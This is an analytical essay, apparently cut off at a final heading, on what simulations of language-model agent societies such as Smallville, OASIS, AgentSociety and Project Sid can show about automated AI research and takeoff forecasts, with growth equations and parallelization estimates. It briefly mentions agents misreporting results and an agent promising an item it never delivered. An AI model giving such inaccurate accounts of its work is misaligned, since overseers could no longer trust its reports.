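# What social simulations of language-model agents can and cannot show about automated AI research organizations

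## Agent societies, research teams and the forecasting question

A social simulation of language-model agents is a program in which many copies of a language model act as the inhabitants of a shared world. Each copy has a character, a memory and a set of possible actions. The agents meet, talk and trade, and researchers record what happens. Since 2023, these populations have grown from 25 agents to a million, and researchers have reported gossip, friendships, polarized opinions, specialized occupations and taxes among them.

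These results interest people who forecast AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems would do the work of improving AI and progress might speed up a great deal. Fortune (2026) describes the worry behind the more dramatic forecasts, which is that a system that keeps optimizing its own code and training could set off a "hard takeoff" or "intelligence explosion". The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much research a very large group of AI researchers would get done. A simulation in which a thousand agents form a division of labour in a game doesn't show this on its own, because of how these worlds work and what their builders measure.

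### How an agent society works

An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it act, see the results and act again. The model only turns one text into another. Ordinary code writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out the action it specifies and puts the outcome into the next prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

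An agent society is a simulated population of language-model agents that have roles or personas but no shared task with a scored result. An earlier definition, in the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), requires the setting to be open, persistent, situated and organized, but does not address whether the agents have a task.

Many later simulators borrow from the design that *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used for a cartoon town called Smallville. Each inhabitant starts as a one-paragraph description, which the program splits at the semicolons, storing each phrase as one of the inhabitant's first memories. John Lin, for example, starts with memories that he runs the pharmacy, loves his family and has known the couple next door for a few years.

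From then on the program logs everything the agent perceives, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The log soon grows too long to paste into a prompt, so before each decision the program scores every entry and passes on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance starts as the model's rating from 1 to 10 (tidying a room gets 2, asking a crush on a date gets 8). Relevance measures how close the entry's text is in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a game day, when enough important things have happened, the program also asks the model for general conclusions about recent events and stores them as memories.

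Plans keep the agent's behavior coherent. The model drafts the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student called Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. At every time step, the program shows each agent what is nearby, the model determines whether the agent continues its plan or reacts, and a server updates the town.

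The way Smallville handles objects matters for anyone thinking about research. When an agent uses an object, the program prompts a language model for the object's new state. A coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee" because the model generated that description, and it breaks only if some text makes it break.

### From 25 agents to a million

Park and colleagues ran 25 agents for two game days on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. By the end, 13 agents knew of the party and 8 knew of Sam's candidacy. Isabella invited 12 agents, and 5 came. Of the 7 who stayed away, 3 cited other commitments and 4 expressed interest but never planned to go. The run cost thousands of dollars and took several days of real time.

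Those counts are modest and careful. The controlled half of the evaluation measured believability instead. 100 people ranked interview answers, and the full design's answers ranked above those from its stripped-down versions and those that crowdworkers had written in character. Believability is a sensible test for Smallville's inhabitants because they were roughly game characters.

Later simulations had larger populations. Project Sid, a 2024 experiment with up to a thousand agents in the game Minecraft, reported agents working as farmers, miners and guards. It is the obvious model for the division of labour in the opening question. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million users of the social networks X and Reddit. Its agents could take 21 kinds of action, such as posting, following or muting, and a recommendation system selected what each one saw.

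The largest OASIS run simulated a million agents, but there was less activity than that number suggests. The run lasted 60 time steps of three minutes each, about three hours of simulated time, and occupied 24 A100 graphics processors for up to a week. An ordinary user had a 1% chance of being activated in each step. That averages 0.6 turns per user over the whole run, and more than half of the users would never have had a turn. The agents ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model even for 2024.

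*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates fewer agents in more detail, with over 10,000 agents who have jobs, bank accounts and emotions and commute through a simulated city. Each agent has about 492 interactions a day, of which about 466 are queries to the city and about 9 are messages to other agents. A forecaster could easily misread the paper's speed test, which used the model DeepSeek-V3. With 10,000 agents, a single round took 5,681 seconds when the engine divided them into 8 parallel groups and 459 seconds with 32. These times measure how fast computers can run the simulation, and they would be about the same whether or not the agents achieved anything.

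The number of simulated agents has kept rising, at least in paper titles, where the largest so far is in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025). These counts are hard to compare. For example, Yang and colleagues list AgentTorch at 8.4 million agents, but its language model answers for types of people, such as an age group, rather than for each person.

### What an automated research organization would be

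Takeoff forecasters imagine an organization of many copies of a strong model, all working to improve AI. Some copies would propose experiments, others would write and run the code, and others would judge the results and decide what to try next. Such an organization would be one kind of agent research team, which is a group of agents that works towards one research goal and produces testable results.

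Small pieces of an automated research organization already exist. The AI Scientist (Yamada et al., 2026) produces research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set agents to work on one open problem, how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The programmer Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent runs machine-learning experiments on its own. Shopify's chief executive ran it overnight on company data, and Fortune reported that it completed 37 experiments and achieved a 19% performance gain. The newsletter ExoBrain (2026) quotes Karpathy's larger aim as "not to emulate a single PhD student" but a whole research community.

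These systems differ from Smallville in where their results come from. A training script runs on a real machine, and the model it trains may fail to improve even if the agents wrote that it would. Agents can still misreport the result or pick a bad measure, but researchers can check their claims against the training run.

Van Duijn and colleagues' textbook treats task-solving teams and social simulations as two ends of a spectrum. At one end, researchers ask how well a team of agents solves its task, and at the other, they study the pattern of interaction itself. Both kinds of system can assign roles to agents, so roles don't distinguish them. MetaGPT, one of the systems in the textbook, casts its agents as product manager, architect, engineer and tester, much as a simulated town casts them as pharmacists and students. But MetaGPT's agents have to deliver a piece of software, and the software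 can fail.

### Three uses of a simulation

Most often the agents stand in for people. Experiments on human populations are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so social scientists run them on agents instead. They hope the agents will respond as people would, a property that the survey *From Individual to Society* (2024) calls algorithmic fidelity. A typical case is the gun-control experiment in AgentSociety. In that experiment, 52% of agents who received persuasive messages only from their own side became more polarized, compared with 39% of a control group, while 89% of those who received messages only from the opposing side became more moderate.

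Such figures are useful only if people behave the same way. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that convincing role-play is poor evidence of this, since an agent can produce a plausible transcript through the wrong decision process. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, add that language models tend to answer as an "average persona", so simulated populations show less variety than real ones. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed had explicitly checked for this.

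Other researchers study agents for their own sake. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes language models as both a method for social science and one of its objects, and *Is There Any Social Principle for LLM-Based Agents?* had already hinted in 2023 that groups of agents might not behave like groups of humans. In OASIS, for example, Yang and colleagues gave some Reddit comments an initial dislike and compared their later scores with those from an experiment on people. The people tended to raise the scores of the disliked comments, while the agents tended to lower them further. That is a defect in a simulator of Reddit, but it is a finding for someone studying how Llama agents behave in groups. Moltbook, a social network whose members are all agents, is another case. Li and Tao mention reports of governance structures, token economies and a religion among its tens of thousands of members,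 which would be worth studying even if no human community had ever looked like that.

A takeoff forecaster wants to use the agents as a model of a future AI organization, so they need to resemble that organization rather than people. The sameness that makes a simulated electorate unrealistic may be quite accurate for a laboratory staffed by copies of one model. A close match to human behaviour is of very little use to the forecaster. For example, OASIS reproduced the spread of real rumours on X with an error of around 30%, which is informative about rumours but not about research.

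Park and colleagues built their simulator to create believable characters, Yang and colleagues built theirs to study social media, and Piao and colleagues built theirs as a test bed for social scientists and policymakers. None of these three big simulators was designed to model an AI laboratory. Forecasters who apply the results to an AI research organization are making their own inference, and they have to account for four differences between the simulations and such an organization.

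| | Agent society | Research team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measured | What the population does or says: who heard the news, whose opinion moved | Progress on the research problem, such as a better-trained model |
| Task scored | No shared task with a score | One goal, with results that a program or an experiment can test |
| Model strength | Often small or cheap: gpt-3.5-turbo in Generative Agents, Llama-3-8B in OASIS | The strongest model the organization can run |
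| Horizon | Short: two game days in Generative Agents, 60 time steps in OASIS | As long as the research takes, with later experiments resting on earlier ones |

The differences in model strength and horizon are partly due to cost. Each agent's turn requires at least one model call, so a builder with a fixed budget who wants more agents has to use weaker models or shorter runs. The largest populations therefore tend to be the least like a research organization in these two respects, which is a problem because their size draws forecasters' attention.

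### Four checks on a simulation result

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI progress would go once AI does the research. It needs numbers, among them the parallelization exponent, the power to which the model raises the number of researchers to get effective research effort. "The agents divided the labour among themselves" is not a number of that kind, though a simulation might in principle yield one. Four checks help to decide whether a given result has any bearing on such a model:

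1. Did the researchers count the outcome, or does it rest on what the agents said and on anecdotes that the researchers chose?
2. Did the experimental design, through its personas, prompts or rules, produce the result?
3. Did the agents have a task that a program or a test could score?
4. How strong were the models, and how long did they run?

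## What takeoff models need to know about many AI researchers

Most takeoff models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a society's researchers produce new technology. Takeoff modellers apply it to an AI company developing AI software. The parallelization exponent is one of the equation's few parameters, and its effect on a forecast depends on the others.

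### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds the model up from simpler growth equations. In its most convenient form it is:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, so a software level that grows by 50% a year has the same growth rate whether it starts high or low. (Ord's version gives the absolute increase in A, so its last term is A^(1−β).) The symbols are:

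- A is the level of AI software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of a researcher.
- λ is the parallelization exponent, which lies between 0 and 1. Economists call the loss it describes "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
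- β is a number above 0 for how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold improvement in software halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve. AI companies have kept progress going partly by hiring.

Once AI does the research, better software also adds labour, because more agents fit on the same computers. If C is the compute that runs the agents, then:

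L = C × A

Putting this into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of software multiplies research effort by 2^λ and makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of software rises. If they are equal, software grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though the number of agents keeps rising.

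When progress accelerates in this equation, the level of software becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the equation as a description of progress for some period before a limit takes effect. Davidson and Houlden include such a limit. They guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI has taken over AI research, and they make the returns to research fall as software approaches that limit.

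### More copies and faster copies

The exponent λ matters a great deal when the number of researchers changes by a large factor. A thousand times as many copies would give about 126 times the research effort if λ is 0.7, and about 16 times if λ is 0.4.

| Increase in copies | Effort at λ = 0.4 | Effort at λ = 0.6 | Effort at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | 5 times |
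| 1,000 times | 16 times | 63 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 250 times | 4,000 times | 16,000 times |

Speed is different. A researcher who works ten times faster does ten months of work in a month, and each step can still build on the one before it. Nobody duplicates anything, so the exponent doesn't apply:

research effort = serial speed × copies^λ

Running an AI researcher ten times faster therefore gives ten times the effort, as long as the researcher doesn't have to wait for anything. To get the same gain by adding copies, a company would need 27 times as many at λ = 0.7 and 316 times as many at λ = 0.4.

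Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use this difference in a thought experiment about an AI company with fewer researchers and less serial time than today's companies but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than today's companies should expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The inference depends on the assumption that returns above the present size of a company resemble returns below it. Companies may already have captured most of the gain from adding people, in which case enlarging them would help much less than shrinking them would hurt.

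Social simulations tend to vary the number of agents but not their serial speed. In OASIS, for example, a time step covers the same amount of simulated time however fast the hardware runs it. Even a careful result from such a simulation could only be about a takeoff model's term for the number of copies.

### The published values of λ

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and write in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about its value. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author of the slow-company thought experiment, used 0.7 when estimating whether software progress alone could produce a takeoff. That number came from an earlier takeoff model by Davidson. Greenblatt has also used 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty that people use, and believed that it came from studies of software engineering.

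In a public exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson gave a median of 0.4 for the exponent and agreed that very little constrains its value. Greenblatt objected that this would make a thousand average researchers worth only one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a real AI company. But the same exponent also makes a thousand researchers worth a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt found quite reasonable. Greenblatt's own median for the relevant range was about 0.55.

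I think both reactions can be right if λ changes with the number of researchers. The first few colleagues may add nearly as much as the first researcher did, while the thousandth adds very little. So an exponent measured between one and ten agents may not hold between ten thousand and a million, which is the range that matters in a takeoff.

Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson were discussing different quantities, and that Davidson's 0.4 included the effect of limited compute. Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 is the penalty for parallel work alone, and it becomes 0.3 once they allow for experiments. So 0.3 in one source and 0.6 in another may express the same belief.

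### What past growth can and cannot show

Forecasters do have data on how fast software and research input have grown. If both grew at steady rates over some period, then L^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, since otherwise the growth rate of A would have changed. The labour term was rising at λ times the growth rate of L, and the difficulty term was falling at β times the growth rate of A. For these to cancel:

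λ / β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to recent AI progress. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52.

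Tadepalli lists other central estimates of this ratio, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden arrive at 1.2, which already includes an allowance for experiments. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new and larger hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and each is large enough to matter.

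None of this determines λ itself because, as Tadepalli explains, the level of software has no natural unit. A modeller can choose a finer or coarser scale for A and change β to match, and past growth rates will look the same. Davidson and Houlden handle this in their simulations by drawing the ratio and the penalty for parallel work separately. When they draw a mild penalty, they raise β so that the ratio still fits the evidence.

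Suppose the past ratio is 1.2. Two forecasters who disagree about λ can both fit that history:

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| β that fits the same history | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Effort from 1,000 times more copies | 16 times | 126 times |
| Does progress accelerate? | Yes | Yes |
| Time for each doubling of software | About 5% less than the last | About 8% less than the last |

New evidence on λ would change forecasts of how much progress jumps when a company first switches on a very large number of agents, and of the pace afterwards. It wouldn't change forecasts of whether progress accelerates, because β changes with λ. So a simulation that showed λ to be 0.4 would weaken the case for a sudden jump without affecting the case for or against an intelligence explosion.

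This holds only if AI teams have the same λ as human ones. The historical ratio comes from human researchers, but after automation, progress depends on the agents' λ. Suppose humans have a λ of 0.6 and the past ratio is 1.2, which makes β 0.5. If agents have a λ of 0.45, the extra effort no longer keeps up with the rising difficulty, and progress slows. If they have a λ of 0.7, progress accelerates more than it would with the human λ. The most useful measurement would therefore compare the λ of agents and humans on the same kind of research.

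There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of a model can start with identical weights and the same context. They can share code, experiment logs and machine-readable results without onboarding or years of education. A human team that doubles in size has to spend months teaching new members what the existing members know.

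The sameness of copies is also a weakness. Trammell notes that their biases are highly correlated, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Agents that all favour the same idea will run the same experiment and waste most of their effort. Trammell expects companies to overcome this eventually by training their models to be more varied, but says AI teams today are much less diverse than human teams.

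Evidence on spending also suggests that agents don't yet scale as well as people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observes that agents do better than humans on small research budgets and worse on large ones, so returns to spending on agents diminish more quickly than returns to spending on humans. METR expects this to change at some point. The comparison doesn't give a λ for agents, because dollars can buy longer runs as well as more copies, but it does make it unsafe to assume that agents have the same λ as humans.

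### Experiments as a second input

So far research has needed only labour. Real AI research also needs experiment compute, which someone has to divide among all those agents. Davidson and Houlden combine the two like this:

research input = L^α × E^(1−α)

Here E is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour, which they set at 0.5. They hold E constant, so doubling parallel labour multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2^(0.5 × 0.6), an increase of about 23%.

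Their worked example replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. Having 30 copies multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make software progress about 15 times faster. Setting λ to 0.4 makes it about 11 times faster, and setting it to 0.7 makes it about 18 times faster. A forecaster who accepts this treatment of experiments has less reason to worry about λ than the thousandfold example suggests.

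Davidson and Houlden compare their estimated speed-up of 15 with other guesses. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked for the total and about 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of their estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

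Davidson and Houlden's formula also makes a strong assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure this, at exactly 1. At an elasticity of 0, research needs the two inputs in a fixed proportion, so extra agents are useless without extra experiments. As the elasticity gets very large, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

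If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research input only up to a limit. With equal weights on labour and compute and no penalty for parallel work, an elasticity of 1 means that ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research input, and a thousand times gives 32. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the input, and no amount of labour can more than double the original input. Research input then stops growing while ideas continue to get harder to find, so the takeoff fizzles.

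Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Tadepalli reports that estimates for AI research range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. The result depends heavily on which experiments the estimate counts. AI companies have far more compute than they used to, so they can run many more small experiments. But Davidson and Houlden note that the most important experiments are close in size to the training run of a leading model, and those runs have grown as fast as the compute has. The number of such experiments a company can run may not have risen at all.

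Researchers' own impressions suggest that compute is a fairly loose bottleneck on AI progress. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed takeoff scenario, thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. If research needed fixed proportions of labour and compute, the slowdown would be closer to 90%. But the question was about human researchers with less compute. A thousandfold increase in the number of agents on fixed compute would reduce compute per researcher far more than the tenfold cut the interviewees considered.

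Experiment compute need not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider economy in which progress in each research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce explosive growth within six years. That is slower than the months some forecasters imagine, and it depends on much more than the number of agents in an AI company.

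### Better judgement as well as more researchers

Representing research labor as a single quantity, L, also assumes that researchers differ only in how much labor they supply. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This seems false, because the students might run many experiments without ever trying the important one.

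Tadepalli's model splits research into tasks. Software progress has to extend AI to new tasks, because the ones that still need humans would otherwise hold everything up. It also has to reduce the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do, because otherwise the same compute has to be spread over more and more tasks. Both kinds of progress are fast enough for an intelligence explosion in 49% of the simulation draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so the figure doesn't account for a shortage of experiments.

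Forecasters often call the missing skill research taste or research judgement. It includes choosing which problem to work on, designing an experiment that will settle a question, and knowing when to give up. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* forecasts a fivefold speed-up from an AI that matches the best human programmers but lags in judgement, and a 417-fold speed-up from one that does the work of the best human researchers. These are guesses, but they differ by a factor of about 80, whereas changing λ from 0.4 to 0.7 makes only an 8-fold difference, even with a thousand times more copies.

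Judgement also affects how much compute research needs. An agent doesn't have to run an experiment if it can predict the result, and it uses less compute if it can learn from small models instead of large ones. A strong team of agents might therefore be much less limited by compute than a weak team of the same size.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Another problem with the exponent is that, as long as λ is above 0, enough copies can produce any speed of progress. At λ = 0.4, a trillion times as many copies gives 63,000 times the effort, and a company could get more by adding copies.

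Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop the simulator first.

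Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of agents. At any given time, this technology can make use of only so many researchers, so effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount the technology can absorb.

This ceiling can rise over time, and the outcome depends on how fast:

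- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it never gets in the way and the standard equation survives.
- If it rises faster than the general level of technology but slower than the supply of research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

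Because copies share weights and logs, the ceiling could rise a lot when agents take over from humans. Trammell expects a large one-time jump of this kind. But if the number of agents keeps growing, it could reach the new ceiling, and progress would then depend on how quickly research improves the coordination tools.

Past growth rates reveal little about any of this. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the historical record. In Trammell's model, a ratio of λ to β below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is and says the question has barely been studied, though an experiment with ever larger groups of agents could help.

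Part of the ceiling comes from serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. A training run consists of computations that depend on earlier ones. More compute lets a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes something like a faster chip. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast will spend more of its time waiting if its experiments still take a week.

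Ord examines how such waiting affects the feedback loop. Suppose each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, so that the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, and software can't improve infinitely in finite time, however much each round achieves. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so this limit is little reassurance to anyone worried about the next few rounds.

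Davidson and Houlden tested one source of delay, the time it takes to retrain a model. They assumed that the length of training runs must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and that the company uses some of its software gains to shorten them. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one hardly changed, at around 57%. This result assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and a hard minimum on their length would have a larger effect.

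### Quantities that a simulation would have to inform

A simulation could change a takeoff forecast by supplying evidence on any of five quantities:

1. The parallelization exponent λ. The simulation would have to vary the number of agents on the same research problem and score the progress they make. A comparison with human teams would be more valuable still, because a difference between the two can decide whether progress accelerates.
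2. The ceiling on parallel work. This is the number of agents beyond which another one adds nothing, and a forecaster also needs to know how far better coordination tools can move it.
3. Serial depth. The simulation would need tasks whose later steps really depend on the results of earlier ones, along with a record of how long each step takes.
4. Research judgement. The agents would have to choose among experiments of unequal value, in a setting where a bad choice costs them something.
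5. The need for experiment compute. Experiments would have to use up a limited budget, so that researchers could see how much progress extra agents make when the budget stays the same. In a world like Smallville, where a language model writes the new state of every object, an experiment costs no more than a cup of coffee.

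## First check: was the outcome counted or told as a story?

Language-model agents often describe things that haven't happened. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker et al., 2024), the company Altera's technical report on its Minecraft experiment, gives the example of an agent called Abby whose speech and actions come from separate calls to a language model. When another agent, Bob, asks Abby for a pickaxe, the speech call produces "Sure thing!" while the action call sends her off exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe that doesn't exist. The agents' inventories would show that Abby gave Bob nothing, but a researcher who read only the conversation would record a successful exchange.

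So it matters where each claim in a simulation report comes from. There are three possibilities:

- Counted: a program read the outcome from the state of the environment, such as the items in an inventory or the payments in a ledger.
- Labelled: a language model read what the agents wrote or did and assigned a category or a score, such as "farmer" or 8 out of 10 for likeability.
- Told: the researchers picked out an episode and described it.

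Labelled and told outcomes are both narrated outcomes, because they depend on somebody's reading of the agents' behaviour. A reader can spot them by imagining that the agents had taken the same actions but written different sentences. The agents would still have the same number of diamonds, but the number of "farmers" might change. Even a precise percentage is a narrated outcome if it is calculated from labels. Most reports mix counted, labelled and told outcomes, so a reader has to sort the claims one at a time.

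### Project Sid

The agents in Project Sid ran on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024. Each agent had about ten modules, such as memory, goals and speech, all running at once. A controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules, so that an agent that promised a pickaxe would be more likely to hand one over. For comparison, the team ran some experiments with a module removed, or with a baseline agent that had only memory, the controller and game-playing skills.

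| Experiment | Agents | Running time | Runs | Comparison | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items | 25, kept apart | 30 minutes | 5 | Simpler agents | Inventories (counted) |
| Collecting items for longer | 49, kept apart | 4 hours | 1 shown, with similar repeats | None | Inventories (counted) |
| Taxes and voting | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition | Frozen constitution, baseline agents | Deposits in a chest (counted) |
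| Jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per village | No social module, other village goals | GPT-4o's reading of the agents' goals (labelled) |
| Friendships | 50 | 4 hours | 1 shown per version | No social modules | A model's likeability scores (labelled) |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | None | Keywords in goals and speech |

The item counts are the most solid results. Ahn and colleagues placed 25 explorers too far apart to meet and recorded how many kinds of item each one acquired. After 30 minutes the average was 17. Some agents had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some Minecraft experience. The difference depended mostly on where the agents started. Agents did worse without the module that compares the expected result of an action with the actual one. The count also reflects progress, because the rarer items require a chain of earlier steps.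 To mine a diamond, for example, an agent needs an iron pickaxe, and to make one it must first mine and smelt iron.

But this experiment did not study a society. When the team ran 49 agents for four hours under the same conditions, the agents together acquired about 320 kinds of item, a third of those in the game, and then found hardly any more. That total combines 49 separate searches. Repeating the run with 5, 10 and 20 agents would have provided useful evidence on parallel work. With only one group size, nobody can tell whether the agents were duplicating each other's finds or whether the remaining items were too hard for any of them.

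The tax experiment has a counted outcome and the best controls in the paper. Its 25 taxpayers lived with three agents who campaigned for or against taxes and one who managed elections. Every two minutes, the taxpayers received a signal to put part of their inventory into a community chest. The constitution set the rate at 20%, and they deposited about that much. Halfway through, they voted on amendments that GPT-4o had drafted from their comments. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate dropped to between 5% and 10%, and deposits fell to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners had the opposite effect. When the team froze the constitution, campaigning alone did not change deposits. With baseline agents, deposits rose whichever side was campaigning.

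This suggests that changing a shared document can redirect a research team of 25 agents within minutes, which would help whoever manages them. But it is evidence about obedience, and the share of its inventory that an agent gives up is unrelated to how fast a group solves problems.

Forecasters are most likely to cite the division of labour, a result that depends on how the agents' goals were labelled. Thirty agents with identical personalities shared the goal of creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a goal of its own after reading summaries of what the others were doing. GPT-4o later assigned each agent a job based on these goals, taken five at a time. It labelled an agent whose goal was to automate a farm an engineer, although Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that "farmer" would also have been correct. Without the social module, the jobs were less varied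 and didn't last. Villages with a military goal had scouts and strategists, and villages with an artistic goal had curators.

The team also compared the labels with the agents' logged actions. Farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards crafted fences, while agents with other jobs mostly did none of these things. These counts are good evidence that the goals affected behaviour. But the paper doesn't count what the villages produced, although the team had villages with and without stable jobs and a working method for counting items. If the villages with stable jobs had acquired more items in 20 minutes, that would have been some evidence that dividing the work makes a group more productive. The experiment shows that agents did different things from one another, which might also happen in a badly organized research team.

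The friendship experiment relies even more heavily on a model's judgement. A language model scored how likeable each of 50 agents was from the agent's written personality, and the paper calls this score "true likeability". The model then used the same prompt to score how much the other agents liked that agent, based on their notes. Among the 31 agents with at least five acquaintances, the two scores correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.62 among agents without social modules. A research team would benefit from agents that can tell which colleagues are reliable, but testing this would require measuring reliability from the colleagues' results.

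None of the published results come from the thousand-agent runs that made the project famous. Those runs overloaded the Minecraft server and some agents stopped responding, so the team analysed a single run of 500 agents. A language model summarized the agents' goals into a list of topics, or memes, and the researchers then searched the goals for keywords such as "eco" and "dance". Agents in towns produced more memes per head than agents in the countryside. But the list of memes includes a malfunction, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which the summary describes as an error pattern in which agents relied too heavily on certain resources.

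To study religion, the team gave 20 agents the role of priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Any other agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" was counted as a direct convert, and anyone who said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. The count is exact, but it only measures which words agents used. An agent who asked a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. Agents also couldn't move back down the scale after converting, so the number of direct converts could never fall. That makes it less impressive that the number was still rising after two hours. Counting how many agents in a laboratory mention a hypothesis would have the same weakness, since agents can discuss an idea for hours without testing it.

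### What Altera noticed about technical progress

In its post introducing the project, Altera reported that technical progress "works best with less communication and highly goal-driven agents", at least at the scale it tried. This remark matters more to forecasters than the religion does. Agents that cared too much about their own goals failed at cooperative tasks, so the team settled on agents that kept their own goals but also paid attention to others.

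The post also reports that agents tended to repeat the same actions endlessly. The team gave them a way to track what they were doing and condense it into a short memory, which it calls crucial. In another scenario, a queen delegated tasks such as crafting an iron pickaxe to managers, who delegated them to workers. A single miscommunication sent the group further and further from the original goal.

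These are told outcomes, and the post gives no figures for them. They are still worth taking seriously, because Altera wanted to build agent civilizations and had no reason to play down the benefits of conversation. Each remark suggests something about research teams:

- A team may make more progress if its agents mostly work apart. This is easy to test, since researchers can give the same number of agents the same problem with and without a way to talk.
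- The number of agents running may be much larger than the number doing useful work. A forecaster who multiplies copies by productivity should ask how many are stuck in a loop. It also took engineering to keep Altera's agents active for hours, so their persistence is not something that simply emerges from a large population.
- Long chains of command may be fragile. If each handover preserves the task 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, a task that goes through ten handovers arrives intact only about 60% of the time.

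### Emergence AI's towns

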